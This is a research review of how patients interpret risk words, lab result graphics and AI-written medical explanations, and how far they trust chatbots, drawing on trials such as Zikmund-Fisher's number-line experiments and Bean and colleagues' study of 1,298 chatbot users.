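Words such as "rare" and "common" are easy to read, but people disagree about what they mean. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomised trials of written information about side effects. People who read words overestimated how likely the side effects were, and their estimates were higher than those of people who read numbers.

One reason is that some of these words have official definitions which few patients have ever seen. European guidance on medicine labels uses "common" for side effects that affect between 1% and 10% of people. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, asked four chatbots in March 2025 to put numbers on such words, and compared the answers with the guidance and with earlier research on people:

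| Word | European guidance | Average answer from people | Average answer from the chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 4.2% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 36.2% |

The chatbots also disagreed with one another. Their figures for "common" ranged from 16.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 65.5% for Gemini 2.0.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that chatbots may amplify patients' misunderstandings. They are right when a patient pastes in a document that uses the official definitions. If a leaflet lists a side effect as "common" and the chatbot translates that as one person in three, the patient will greatly overestimate the risk. But when the chatbot chooses the word itself, it should use "common" as ordinary people do rather than follow a definition they have never read. A number would be clearer in both cases.

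The chatbots often didn't give a number unless the researchers required one. Claude gave no number in 31% of its answers and ChatGPT-4o in 94%. Anxious wording in a question made the odds of getting no number 4.6 times as high, so the most worried patients were the most likely to get only words. All four models tested are now out of date, and newer ones may behave differently.

A label can also change which treatment people want. In *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations* (Ahmad, Jensen and colleagues, 2026), 195 US volunteers imagined being 60 and having a sore knee. All read the same MRI finding, a torn meniscus (a pad of cartilage in the knee). They then read a portal message from a doctor, not an AI, that either used neutral wording, called the tear "degenerative", or described "damage".

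Of the volunteers who read about "damage", 73.8% preferred surgery or a steroid injection, compared with 53.7% of those who read the neutral message. Those who read about "damage" were also more likely to expect little improvement from physiotherapy (24.6% against 10.4%). Guidelines generally recommend treating these tears without surgery, so an accurate but harsh word made people less likely to prefer the recommended care.

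The size of this effect is very uncertain. The odds ratio of 2.43 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 5.06, and Ahmad and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. The participants were paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with an average age of 34, yet more than a quarter reported previous knee surgery. That seems high, and some may not have answered carefully.

### Laboratory results on a number line

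Most portals show laboratory results in a table, with the patient's value beside the reference range. Many people can't use even this simple format. In a 2014 experiment in *Numeracy and Literacy Independently Predict Patients’ Ability to Identify Out-of-Range Test Results*, volunteers imagined that they had diabetes and looked for their haemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, in a table that didn't flag high or low values. Only 51% of them recognised that a value of 8.4% was outside the range, according to *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation*.

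Brian Zikmund-Fisher of the University of Michigan and his colleagues then tested whether graphics would help. In May 2016, they showed online volunteers imaginary results from three blood tests, each first slightly outside the reference range and then far outside it. The volunteers saw an ALT (the liver enzyme) of 80 and then 360. They also saw results for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, and for platelets, which help blood to clot. The team randomly assigned each volunteer to one of five formats:

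- a table
- a plain number line with the reference range in green
- a number line with coloured blocks and labels such as "borderline high"
- a number line whose colour changed gradually
- a plain number line with an extra mark, labelled "many doctors are not concerned until here"

*Graphics help patients distinguish between urgent and non-urgent deviations* (Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues, 2017) compared the table with the first three number lines. More than 56% of the people who used the table gave an ALT of 80 and an ALT of 360 the same urgency rating. They could see that both values were too high, but not that 360 was much worse.

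A second paper from the same experiment, *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results* (Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues, 2018), added the marked threshold. For ALT, the mark was at 160. The next table combines the two papers' figures for people who said they would seek care promptly, by asking for the first available appointment or going to a hospital or doctor's office:

| Format | ALT of 80 | Creatinine of 2.2 |
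| --- | --- | --- |
| Table | 73.1% | 64.5% |
| Plain number line | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| Number line with coloured blocks | 58.1% | 53.5% |
| Number line with gradual colour | 48.2% | 52.3% |
| Plain number line with threshold | 34.7% | 35.2% |

The threshold also lowered the perceived urgency of an ALT of 80, from 4.00 with the plain line to 3.08, on a scale from 1 to 6. For creatinine, urgency fell from 4.09 to 3.52. The threshold made little difference for platelets, perhaps because dangerous platelet values are closer to normal ones.

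The threshold made no significant difference to how urgent people thought the extreme results were. An ALT of 360 scored 5.32 with the threshold and 5.44 without it. This is close to ideal for an explanation, since people relaxed about the mild results and stayed alarmed about the serious ones. By contrast, the AI summaries in the lung-screening survey described earlier made volunteers more willing to wait even after the suspicious scan. But the 2018 paper reports intended contact only for the mild results, so its evidence on the extreme ones is only about belief.

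The main difficulty with a threshold is deciding where to put it. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues chose theirs with help from clinicians, and they acknowledge that doctors may disagree and that the right threshold depends on the patient. They set the one for creatinine at 3.0. A value of 2.2 might be nothing new for someone with long-standing kidney disease. But if the 44-year-old woman in the earlier example went from 0.8 to 2.2, her kidneys would have lost much of their function, and she would need prompt care well before reaching 3.0. A fixed threshold would over-reassure her, whereas an AI tool with access to her earlier results could in principle take the change into account.

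Other experiments with graphics have had mixed results. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, a systematic review, found that people sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated the seriousness of slightly abnormal results. In one study in the review, adding personal information to a bar graphic made the risk seem higher, although people preferred the personalised version. In another, older adults who saw graphics rated low-risk results as more serious than did those who got the same results with an explanation in words or on video.

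Underestimating the need for action is more dangerous than overestimating it. *Presentation of laboratory test results in patient portals* reports that many patients underestimated it even when colours and graphics highlighted the abnormal values. The participants were 20 kidney transplant recipients, who have more practice with blood tests than most people. None of the three presentation formats significantly improved their interpretations, though a study this small could only have detected a large improvement.

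### A single score

A chatbot can also reduce a report to one number. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Patient Comprehension and Risk Perception*, Franco, Leussa and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT a publicly available pathology report from a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. ChatGPT wrote a plain-language summary and gave the report a concern score of 6 out of 10. Thirty-three pathologists gave the same report an average score of 2.75.

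In a separate survey of 208 patients, 83% found the summary helpful. However, 36% of the pathologists reported that it left out key clinical details, and 26% identified misleading content. The patients' approval doesn't show whether the score was right. A reader may find the summary helpful and still be more than twice as concerned as a pathologist would think justified.

A single score can steer readers because it combines how likely the finding is to be harmful, how bad the harm would be and how soon the person needs to act. A harmless polyp that calls for another colonoscopy in a few years might score low for danger and higher for follow-up, but "6 out of 10" doesn't separate the two. One reader might take it as a 60% chance of cancer, and another as a reason to phone the clinic today. The number also looks like a measurement, so readers may trust it more than the phrase "moderately concerning".

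Still, one report proves very little about ChatGPT, even though 33 pathologists give a reasonable estimate of how concerned experts are about that report. ChatGPT may have overestimated the concern here and might underestimate it for a report of cancer. It might also give the same report a 4 if asked again. To find out whether its scores are generally too high, researchers would need many reports, from harmless to serious, and several ChatGPT scores for each. They would also need to define the points on the scale, because the difference between the pathologists' 2.75 and ChatGPT's 6 may partly reflect different uses of the scale.

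A simple score doesn't always change people's minds either. Some heart-risk calculators give a "heart age", which is higher than a person's real age if their risk is high. *Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention*, a systematic review, describes a trial that compared heart age with a percentage. People found heart age less credible, and the format made no difference to whether they intended to eat better, exercise more, smoke less or see a doctor. But two weeks later, 32% could recall their heart age, while 16% could recall their percentage.

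### Comparison with the average person

A 12% risk may mean little to someone who has nothing to compare it with. The diabetes-risk tool in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, a study from the University of Waterloo in Canada, therefore showed a person's estimated risk beside the population average. A machine-learning model, not a chatbot, produced the estimate. The 15 participants explored sample data and imagined it was their own.

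The researchers compared perceived and actual understanding for nine of the participants. Six understood the risk display better than they had thought, and three understood it less well. In the Colorado study, by contrast, readers of AI summaries were often confident and wrong. People may underrate their understanding when a display is difficult, just as they can overrate it when a text is easy. But the researchers recruited people they knew, most of whom had a background in science or technology, and graded the answers themselves, so the finding may not apply to patients.

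The interviews are more informative than the scores. Some participants couldn't tell whether the percentage meant the chance of having diabetes now or of getting it later. One asked whether it covered the next ten years or a lifetime. These are very different risks, so a person could read the number correctly and still misunderstand which risk it describes. An AI explanation that gives a risk without a time period is ambiguous in the same way.

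One participant also wanted a comparison with similar people instead of the whole population. That would often be more useful, because a 30-year-old woman's risk of diabetes can be well below the population average but still high for her age. But the Waterloo paper cites an earlier experiment in which comparisons with other people changed neither perceived risk nor treatment intentions.

Participants complained that the tool gave them little they could use to change their behaviour. One had learned that they should look into the subject more, but had no "solid takeaway" for changing their habits the next day. The study ended with the interviews, so it didn't measure what anyone did later.

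A comparison works only if people take in both numbers. *Optimizing Risk Communication for Lynch Syndrome* (Keels, Babicheva and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,041 online volunteers and did not use AI. Lynch syndrome is an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. Icon arrays, which are grids of small symbols with some coloured in, showed the volunteers a risk of 4% for the general population and 61% for people with the syndrome. Some volunteers saw both grids together, and others saw them one at a time and then side by side.

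The order made no significant difference. Both groups put the risk with Lynch syndrome at about 60%, which is nearly right. But they put the risk for the general population at 47% and 50%, although they had just seen a picture showing 4%. Their estimates imply that the syndrome raises the risk by a factor of about 1.3 at most, when the true factor is about 15. A quiz only on the risk with Lynch syndrome would not have revealed this error.

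Careless answers may explain some of this. A third of the volunteers said they had had cancer, although their average age was 35. In one group, the estimates for the general population varied almost as much as random numbers between 0 and 100 would. Keels and colleagues conclude that icon arrays are reliable, but every volunteer saw one, so the trial can't show whether they work better than plain numbers.

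The trial also tested a sentence meant to influence what volunteers intended to do. Some volunteers read that many patients share their genetic results with family members, but they were no more likely than the others to say they would tell their own relatives.

### Near and distant risks

A risk can seem more pressing if it is close in time. *The impact of temporal framing of breast cancer risk* (Stoffel, Natale and von Wagner, 2025) tested this, again without AI, on 1,052 women in England aged 40 to 50. Half read that 1 in 69 women is diagnosed with breast cancer between the ages of 40 and 50. The other half read that 1 in 29 is diagnosed between 60 and 70.

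Women who read about the nearer risk felt that breast cancer was closer in time (odds ratio 1.42). They did not think that it was more serious or that learning to check their breasts was more important, nor did they intend to check more often. When offered the choice to read more about self-checks or skip the page, 59.9% chose to read, compared with 61.2% of the other group.

The null result is hard to interpret because the nearer risk was also less than half as large (1.4% against 3.4%), so the effects of timing and size may have cancelled out. Stoffel and colleagues could not have avoided this without giving women false numbers. An AI explanation faces the same constraint, since a ten-year risk will nearly always be smaller than a lifetime risk.

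The researchers chose the "1 in x" form because it did well in a preliminary survey of 201 women. That survey is weak support because its three messages supposedly described the same risk, but one gave the share of breast cancer patients who were over 65, which is a different quantity. A known drawback of the form is that a bigger number means a smaller risk. In the main experiment, about 17% of the women failed to pick 1 in 10 as a higher risk than 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Counts out of the same total, such as 14 and 34 in 1,000, avoid this problem.

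### From intention to behaviour

Few researchers have followed people long enough to see whether framing changes what they do, and the existing evidence is discouraging. *Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention* describes a trial in which risk ratios, compared with percentages, made people think their risk was higher, worry more and intend to change their lifestyle. The effect on intentions was only just statistically significant. In another trial, patients who learned their risk as a percentage found the information clearer than patients who learned only about risk factors, but the two groups did not differ in health behaviour, blood pressure, smoking or medication use.

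The most immediate response to a test result is contacting a doctor, which portals record automatically. *Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* describes a study of more than 829,000 real outpatient results from 2024. Patients sent a message within 24 hours of release for 17.4% of the results they looked at. Adding patient-friendly educational material did not meaningfully reduce the number of messages.

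In Zikmund-Fisher's experiment, by contrast, 73.1% of volunteers who saw a mildly raised ALT in a table said they would seek care promptly. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the real results were probably normal and some patients may have phoned instead. General educational material is also a weaker intervention than a mark showing when doctors become concerned. But if real patients contact their doctors much less often than volunteers say they would, a mark that cuts intended contact by 20 percentage points would reduce actual contact by much less.

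## Do readers notice mistakes, and whom do they believe?

Readers probably miss most mistakes in an AI explanation, because checking the explanation takes the medical knowledge they went to the AI for. They have to judge it by things like how well it reads, whether it fits what they expected and whether anyone contradicts it.

### Which mistakes a reader can catch

Someone who asks a chatbot a general health question may have nothing to compare the answer with. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes this as a "source barrier", and adds that a chatbot may misrepresent its sources even when it cites them. A person reading about her own test result is better off, because she also has the original report. But comparing the two texts exposes only some kinds of mistake. Here are three that an AI could make about the 44-year-old woman in the earlier example (all invented):

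| Mistake | Original results | AI explanation | Could she catch it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual error | A 4 mm nodule | "A spot 4 cm across" | Yes, if she compares the two |
| Omission | "No routine follow-up in a low-risk patient" | "You do not need another scan." | Probably not |
| Misplaced emphasis | ALT of 41, flagged as high; haemoglobin of 13.4, down from 15.4 last year | A long paragraph on the ALT, then "Your other results are in the normal range." | Almost certainly not |

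She can catch the wrong size because comparing two measurements takes no medical training. Other factual errors are harder to catch. If she read in the explanation that ALT measures how well her kidneys work, she would find nothing in the original report to contradict it.

The omission is harder still to notice. She might see that the words "in a low-risk patient" are missing and assume that the AI dropped them as jargon, since a summary is supposed to leave things out. In the haemoglobin example, every sentence in the explanation is true. A fall of 2 g/dL in a year can be a sign of slow bleeding, and a doctor might well ask about it, but the laboratory flagged only the ALT.

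Radiologists in the Munich trial found slightly more omissions than factual errors. A reader who checks every number against the original report could therefore still miss a large share of the problems.

Researchers often have doctors and lay people judge different aspects of AI answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten lay people rated the same chatbot answers to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The doctors scored accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people scored trustworthiness and ease of understanding. Lay people's accuracy scores would be a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, but researchers can check whether lay people trust less accurate answers less.

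### Good and bad answers, side by side

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this on 300 online volunteers in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which *NEJM AI* published in 2025. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". From these ratings, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

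GPT-3 is several generations old, so the 44% doesn't show how often current models err. The questions were also about medicine in general, such as when to worry about a baby's cough, and the volunteers had not asked them. The study is still useful because it shows how people judge fluent medical text when some of it is wrong.

In the first of three experiments, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, about the same as chance. They rated their confidence at around 3.9 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

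In the second, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them:

| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy, from 1 to 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfying, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention, from 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

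The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly better than the doctors' answers in the first three rows. The low-accuracy AI answers scored about the same as the doctors' in every row, so people were roughly as willing to follow low-accuracy AI advice as a doctor's.

The summary on MIT Media Lab's project page, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, goes further and describes volunteers as ready to "incorrectly seek unnecessary medical attention". The ratings don't support that, because willingness to seek care barely differed between the three kinds of answer, and a rating of 3.66 can't show whether a visit would have been unnecessary.

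The volunteers weren't completely blind to quality. They rejected 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers as invalid, compared with 5% of the high-accuracy ones. To see how much this would help, suppose someone reads 100 AI answers in the original proportions, 56 of high accuracy and 44 of low accuracy, and believes only those that seem valid:

high-accuracy answers believed = 56 × 0.95 ≈ 53

low-accuracy answers believed = 44 × 0.87 ≈ 38

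share of believed answers with low accuracy = 38 / (53 + 38) ≈ 42%

Her judgement would reduce the share of low-accuracy answers from 44% to 42%, which is almost no protection.

However, some of the "low-accuracy" answers may have been decent, and the volunteers who accepted them may have been right. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if three doctors rated it "maybe" and one rated it "yes". The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers, which may have lowered their ratings. In a follow-up comparison, doctors who knew the source rated the AI answers well below the human ones for accuracy, while a separate group who didn't know rated the two about equally.

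The volunteers may also have been responding to the quality of the writing. One HealthTap answer that Shekar and colleagues reproduce, about taping an American football player's fingers, is full of typos. The AI and doctors' answers scored similarly on a readability formula, but people rated the AI answers easier to understand (4.58 and 4.48, against 3.97 for the doctors' answers).

Another of their examples shows how little a lay reader has to judge an answer by. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drain. GPT-3's answer was that surgery might help but was "not guaranteed" to. A reader who saw only GPT-3's answer would find a cautious sentence and no sign that it was poor advice.

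In the third experiment, another 100 people were told that all the answers came from a doctor, from an AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly made little difference, but people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more under the doctor label than under either of the others. This finding is tentative because the experiment had only about 33 people per label and made many comparisons. If it holds for test results, a reviewed explanation labelled as AI-assisted might earn less trust than the same text under a doctor's name alone.

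Medical training helps people notice an AI's mistakes, but physicians still accept some of them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes 46 physicians who answered medical questions first alone and then with an AI model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a source seemed to support the AI's answer, they adopted correct advice more often (77%, up from 34%) but resisted incorrect advice less often (35%, down from 92%). The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so those already persuaded by the AI may have been quicker to see support. Even so, a patient is unlikely to do better than a physician at resisting a wrong answer with a convincing citation.

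### When the AI and the radiologist disagree

A reader who can't check an explanation can still notice when two sources contradict each other. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, studied how people respond. In April and May 2024, they recruited 1,828 US adults and asked them to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. They dropped 222 people who had finished in three minutes or less, which left 1,606 with an average age of 51.

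Everyone read a result and a transcript of a follow-up conversation. In the milder reading, the nodule measured 7 mm, the risk of cancer was 1% to 2%, and the advice was to repeat the scan in six months. In the more worrying reading, it measured 9 mm, the risk was 5% to 15%, and the advice was to have a PET-CT, a more detailed scan, immediately. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four combinations:

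| AI's advice | Radiologist's advice | Agreement with the radiologist, from 1 to 6 | Preferred the immediate scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | Wait six months | 4.57 | 37% |
| Wait six months | Wait six months | 4.55 | 37% |
| Wait six months | Scan now | 4.63 | 64% |
| Scan now | Wait six months | 4.01 | 52% |

An AI assessment that agreed with the radiologist's made no difference. One that was more worrying than the radiologist's raised the share of people who wanted the immediate scan by 15 percentage points. People in that group also rated the radiologist lower as a provider, at 6.82 out of 10 compared with about 7.5 in the other groups. The rating did not drop when the radiologist's assessment was the more worrying one.

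More people wanted the immediate scan when only the radiologist recommended it (64%) than when only the AI did (52%), so the last row doesn't show that people believe AI over doctors. They seem to have favored the more worrying opinion, and to have given somewhat more weight to the radiologist's.

The experiment also has no group in which a second human radiologist disagreed with the first, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the AI and how much from hearing any alarming second opinion. Someone who has just read that her risk of cancer may be 15% has good reason to want another scan, whether a radiologist or an AI measured the nodule.

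General attitudes to medicine also mattered. About 40% of participants were "maximisers", who prefer to do everything possible, and 19% were "minimisers", who prefer to do only what is necessary. When the radiologist recommended more testing than the AI did, maximisers agreed with the radiologist 0.82 points more than people in the middle did, and minimisers agreed 0.43 points less. These differences largely cancelled out, so the average in the third row is unremarkable.

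Madanay and colleagues expect that doctors may feel pressure to match the AI or to order more tests than it recommends, partly to avoid legal trouble. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't report whether participants would have sued. It also doesn't report how worried they were, so fear of cancer is only a likely explanation for their choices.

The AI in this experiment read the scan itself, whereas an AI explanation starts from the radiologist's report. But patients can create the same kind of disagreement at home. If the woman's report recommends no routine follow-up and a chatbot suggests another scan to be safe, she may well want the scan and think a little less of the radiologist. If the nodule is harmless, the scan would bring more radiation, expense and worry for no benefit.

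### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

The source of the advice matters less than one might expect. In July 2025, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional patient asked for advice (*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, 2026). One patient asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower their cholesterol, and another asked whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort. A third conversation, about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, tested political slant. The researchers registered their main hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

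Each participant learned that the advice came from one of three sources: a licensed nurse writing through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. For the questions about cholesterol and chest discomfort, the average ratings were:

| | Nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility of the advice, from 1 to 5 | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Patient should follow it, from 1 to 4 | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |

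People found the human nurse more credible than the AI, and describing the AI as a medical specialist didn't make it more credible. The nurse's lead was 8% to 10% of the scale for credibility but only about 5% of the scale for what the patient should do, so readers can evidently find a source less credible and still think its advice worth following.

The nurse's lead in credibility was statistically no different for chest discomfort than for the lower-stakes question about eggs and cholesterol. But people were more skeptical of advice that went against common sense when the stakes were higher. Half of the participants read such advice, which the researchers had written to be surprising but accurate. For cholesterol, the advice was that full-fat dairy was fine if the patient cut down on carbohydrates. For chest discomfort, it was to treat acid reflux, because a heart attack was unlikely in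 that patient's circumstances. Surprising advice lost 0.20 points of credibility on the cholesterol question and 0.48 on the chest question, which is more than the nurse's lead over either AI.

There was only one conversation at each level of risk, so something other than the stakes could explain the difference. But the difference fits the radiology experiment. In both studies, people who knew that something serious was possible were reluctant to accept the more reassuring advice.

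This seems to conflict with the lung-screening survey described earlier, in which AI summaries made volunteers more willing to wait even after a suspicious scan. Volunteers may have accepted those summaries because they restated the radiologist's own report, and no second opinion or strong expectation gave volunteers a reason to object. If so, people's suspicion of reassurance would protect them from an AI explanation that openly contradicts their doctor, but not from one that leaves out the phrase "in a low-risk patient".

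People who judge advice by common sense also reject some good advice. A result marked "HIGH" looks like bad news, so readers may resist an explanation that it is probably harmless, as people did the advice about acid reflux. Landrum and colleagues didn't test any clearly incorrect advice, so their experiment can't show whether people would have spotted it.

They also found that people who were more sceptical of medicine, for instance because they believed they understood their health better than most doctors, rated the AI nurse as more competent. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the correlation was weak (0.18) and did not appear for ChatGPT. Earlier research that the paper cites links such scepticism to delaying or avoiding visits to the doctor, so if the correlation holds up, the people most inclined to believe a medical AI could be among the least likely to have a doctor correct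 it.

### Doubting AI and using it anyway

People often express more doubt in polls than they did in these experiments. In an April 2026 Pew survey reported by Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated health information from chatbots as extremely or very accurate, while nearly half rated it very convenient. According to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*, 65% of people who got information from healthcare providers rated it highly accurate.

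The share of users who trust AI depends heavily on how the question is asked. In KFF's February and March poll, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to give reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a late 2025 West Health and Gallup survey in which only 33% of recent users trusted the information and 34% distrusted it. The other 33% chose neither, and many of them might have picked "a fair amount" if that had been an option.

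Yet 14% of the recent users in the Gallup survey said that AI information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Since only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the information, at least 10 of every 14 people who skipped a visit did so without strong trust. The published totals don't show how many of them trusted it somewhat, or whether the visits were needed or related to test results.

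The survey's projection that 14 million adults skipped a visit looks too high. A quarter of the roughly 267 million US adults had used AI for health, and 14% of that quarter is about 9 million.

People can reasonably rely on an AI explanation they only half trust, because the alternative is often a doctor's explanation next week or none at all. Only 18% of AI health users told KFF that a major reason they used it was that it was as reliable as a provider, while far more wanted a quick answer. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust among people without regular access to care, who have fewer alternatives.

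Some people may also use AI in ways that allow for their doubts. In KFF's poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health said they followed up with a doctor or other provider. Someone who reads an AI explanation to prepare for an appointment takes less risk than someone who reads it to decide whether to make one. The explanation can help a patient think of questions even if she doesn't rely on its answers, which may be why Pew Research Center found in June that 95% of people who use chatbots for health call the information at least somewhat helpful.

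Polls also ask about AI in general, whereas a reader judges one explanation of her own result. She may believe that chatbots often make mistakes and still see nothing wrong with the clear, polite paragraph in front of her. Knowing that an AI wrote it may not change her mind much, since the labels in Shekar's third experiment had little effect. Even so, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) describes a survey in which 72% said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about using AI in their care.

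The most worrying explanation is that people distrust AI but trust themselves to spot its mistakes. In KFF's June 2026 poll, 56% of adults, and 69% of those who used AI for health at least monthly, were confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. In 2024, KFF had found that 56% were not confident of telling true from false in chatbot information, though that question wasn't limited to health. Models have become more accurate since then, so users may have seen fewer mistakes and concluded that they are good at catching them. Neither poll tested how well people catch mistakes, and Shekar's volunteers could barely filter out the weaker answers.

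*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) concludes that if people can't reliably verify an answer, it is more useful to decide whether to ask an AI a particular question at all. The woman with the nodule can safely ask a chatbot what "nodule" means, because a mistake there would probably do her little harm, but she should ask her doctor whether she needs another scan.

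## What changes when people question a chatbot themselves?

A written summary gives every reader the same text, but in a chat the reader decides what to paste, how much of her history to add, what to ask and when to stop. She can ask about the one thing that worries her, but she also has to supply facts that she may not know are important. In the best-known experiment, people who consulted a chatbot about a medical problem made no better decisions than people who used their usual sources.

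### One blood value, five correct answers

Suppose that a woman of 31 pastes one line of her blood test into a chatbot: creatinine 1.2 mg/dL, reference range 0.5–1.1, flagged as high. In this invented example, the correct answer depends on what else she types:

| What she adds | A correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | This is slightly high, which is often harmless. Ask your doctor whether to repeat the test. |
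| "I'm taking trimethoprim for a bladder infection." | This antibiotic can raise creatinine without harming the kidneys. Tell the person who prescribed it. |
| "I'm 30 weeks pregnant." | Creatinine normally falls in pregnancy, so this is clearly too high. Call your maternity unit today. |
| "It was 1.2 last year and the year before." | Your level is stable. Mention it at your next appointment. |
| "It was 0.7 last week." | A rise of about 70% in a week can mean sudden kidney damage. Contact a doctor today. |

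The first answer is reasonable if the chatbot has only the line of results. If she is pregnant and doesn't think to mention it, the same answer could be dangerously reassuring. She would have to know that pregnancy lowers creatinine to see why it matters, and someone who knows that probably doesn't need the chatbot's help with this result. A good chatbot could ask whether she is pregnant, or list the circumstances that would change its answer.

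### An experiment with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do when they have to question a chatbot themselves. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but the fieldwork ran from August to October 2024. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online and asked them to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten medical cases. The cases included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly out of breath, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*.

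Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The conditions a participant named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the NHS website. Each group completed 600 cases. The researchers also gave the full text of the cases directly to the three models:

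| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition. Their odds were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies that they named one in a little under half of cases. The differences between the four groups in choosing the right level of care were small enough to be chance. People chose correctly 43.0% of the time overall, compared with the 20% they would get by guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

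The level of care is what affects a patient's safety, and the models alone got it right only 56.3% of the time, compared with their more striking 94.9% score. Even with perfect communication, people would therefore still have received a lot of bad advice about where to go for care.

### Where the conversations broke down

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the relevant conditions, which shows roughly where the right answers got lost:

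| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
| --- | --- |
| The model reads the full case | 94.9% |
| The chatbot mentions one while talking to a person | About 69% |
| The person names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

The rate fell by about 26 percentage points when the chatbot had to rely on what people told it, and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the final answer. The larger loss therefore came after the chatbot had produced the information.

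The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely to see what went wrong. In 16, people left necessary information out of their first message, and only seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. Patients also add distracting details because they don't know what matters, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). In one conversation, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case.

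The chatbots were inconsistent too. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The later loss happened partly because people couldn't tell the chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions people put in their answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* adds that people didn't always notice or remember the right diagnosis when it came up. The scoring probably made the drop look larger, because people named only 1.33 conditions on average and a shorter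 list has fewer chances to include a correct one.

Developers can't easily find these problems by having an AI model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' performance on a case also only weakly predicted how well people would do on it.

### Does this apply to test results today?

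The experiment is only indirect evidence about test results, because its cases described symptoms, whereas someone with a laboratory report can paste in the whole thing and give the chatbot the right numbers. That should reduce the information lost when people describe their case, though a pasted report may still leave out a pregnancy or a new medicine. It would help less with what people miss in the reply, because they still have to pick out what matters.

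The participants also weren't ill. A real patient knows her medical history better than a volunteer who has just read a paragraph about it, but she may be frightened or in pain, which could make it harder for her to understand what she reads.

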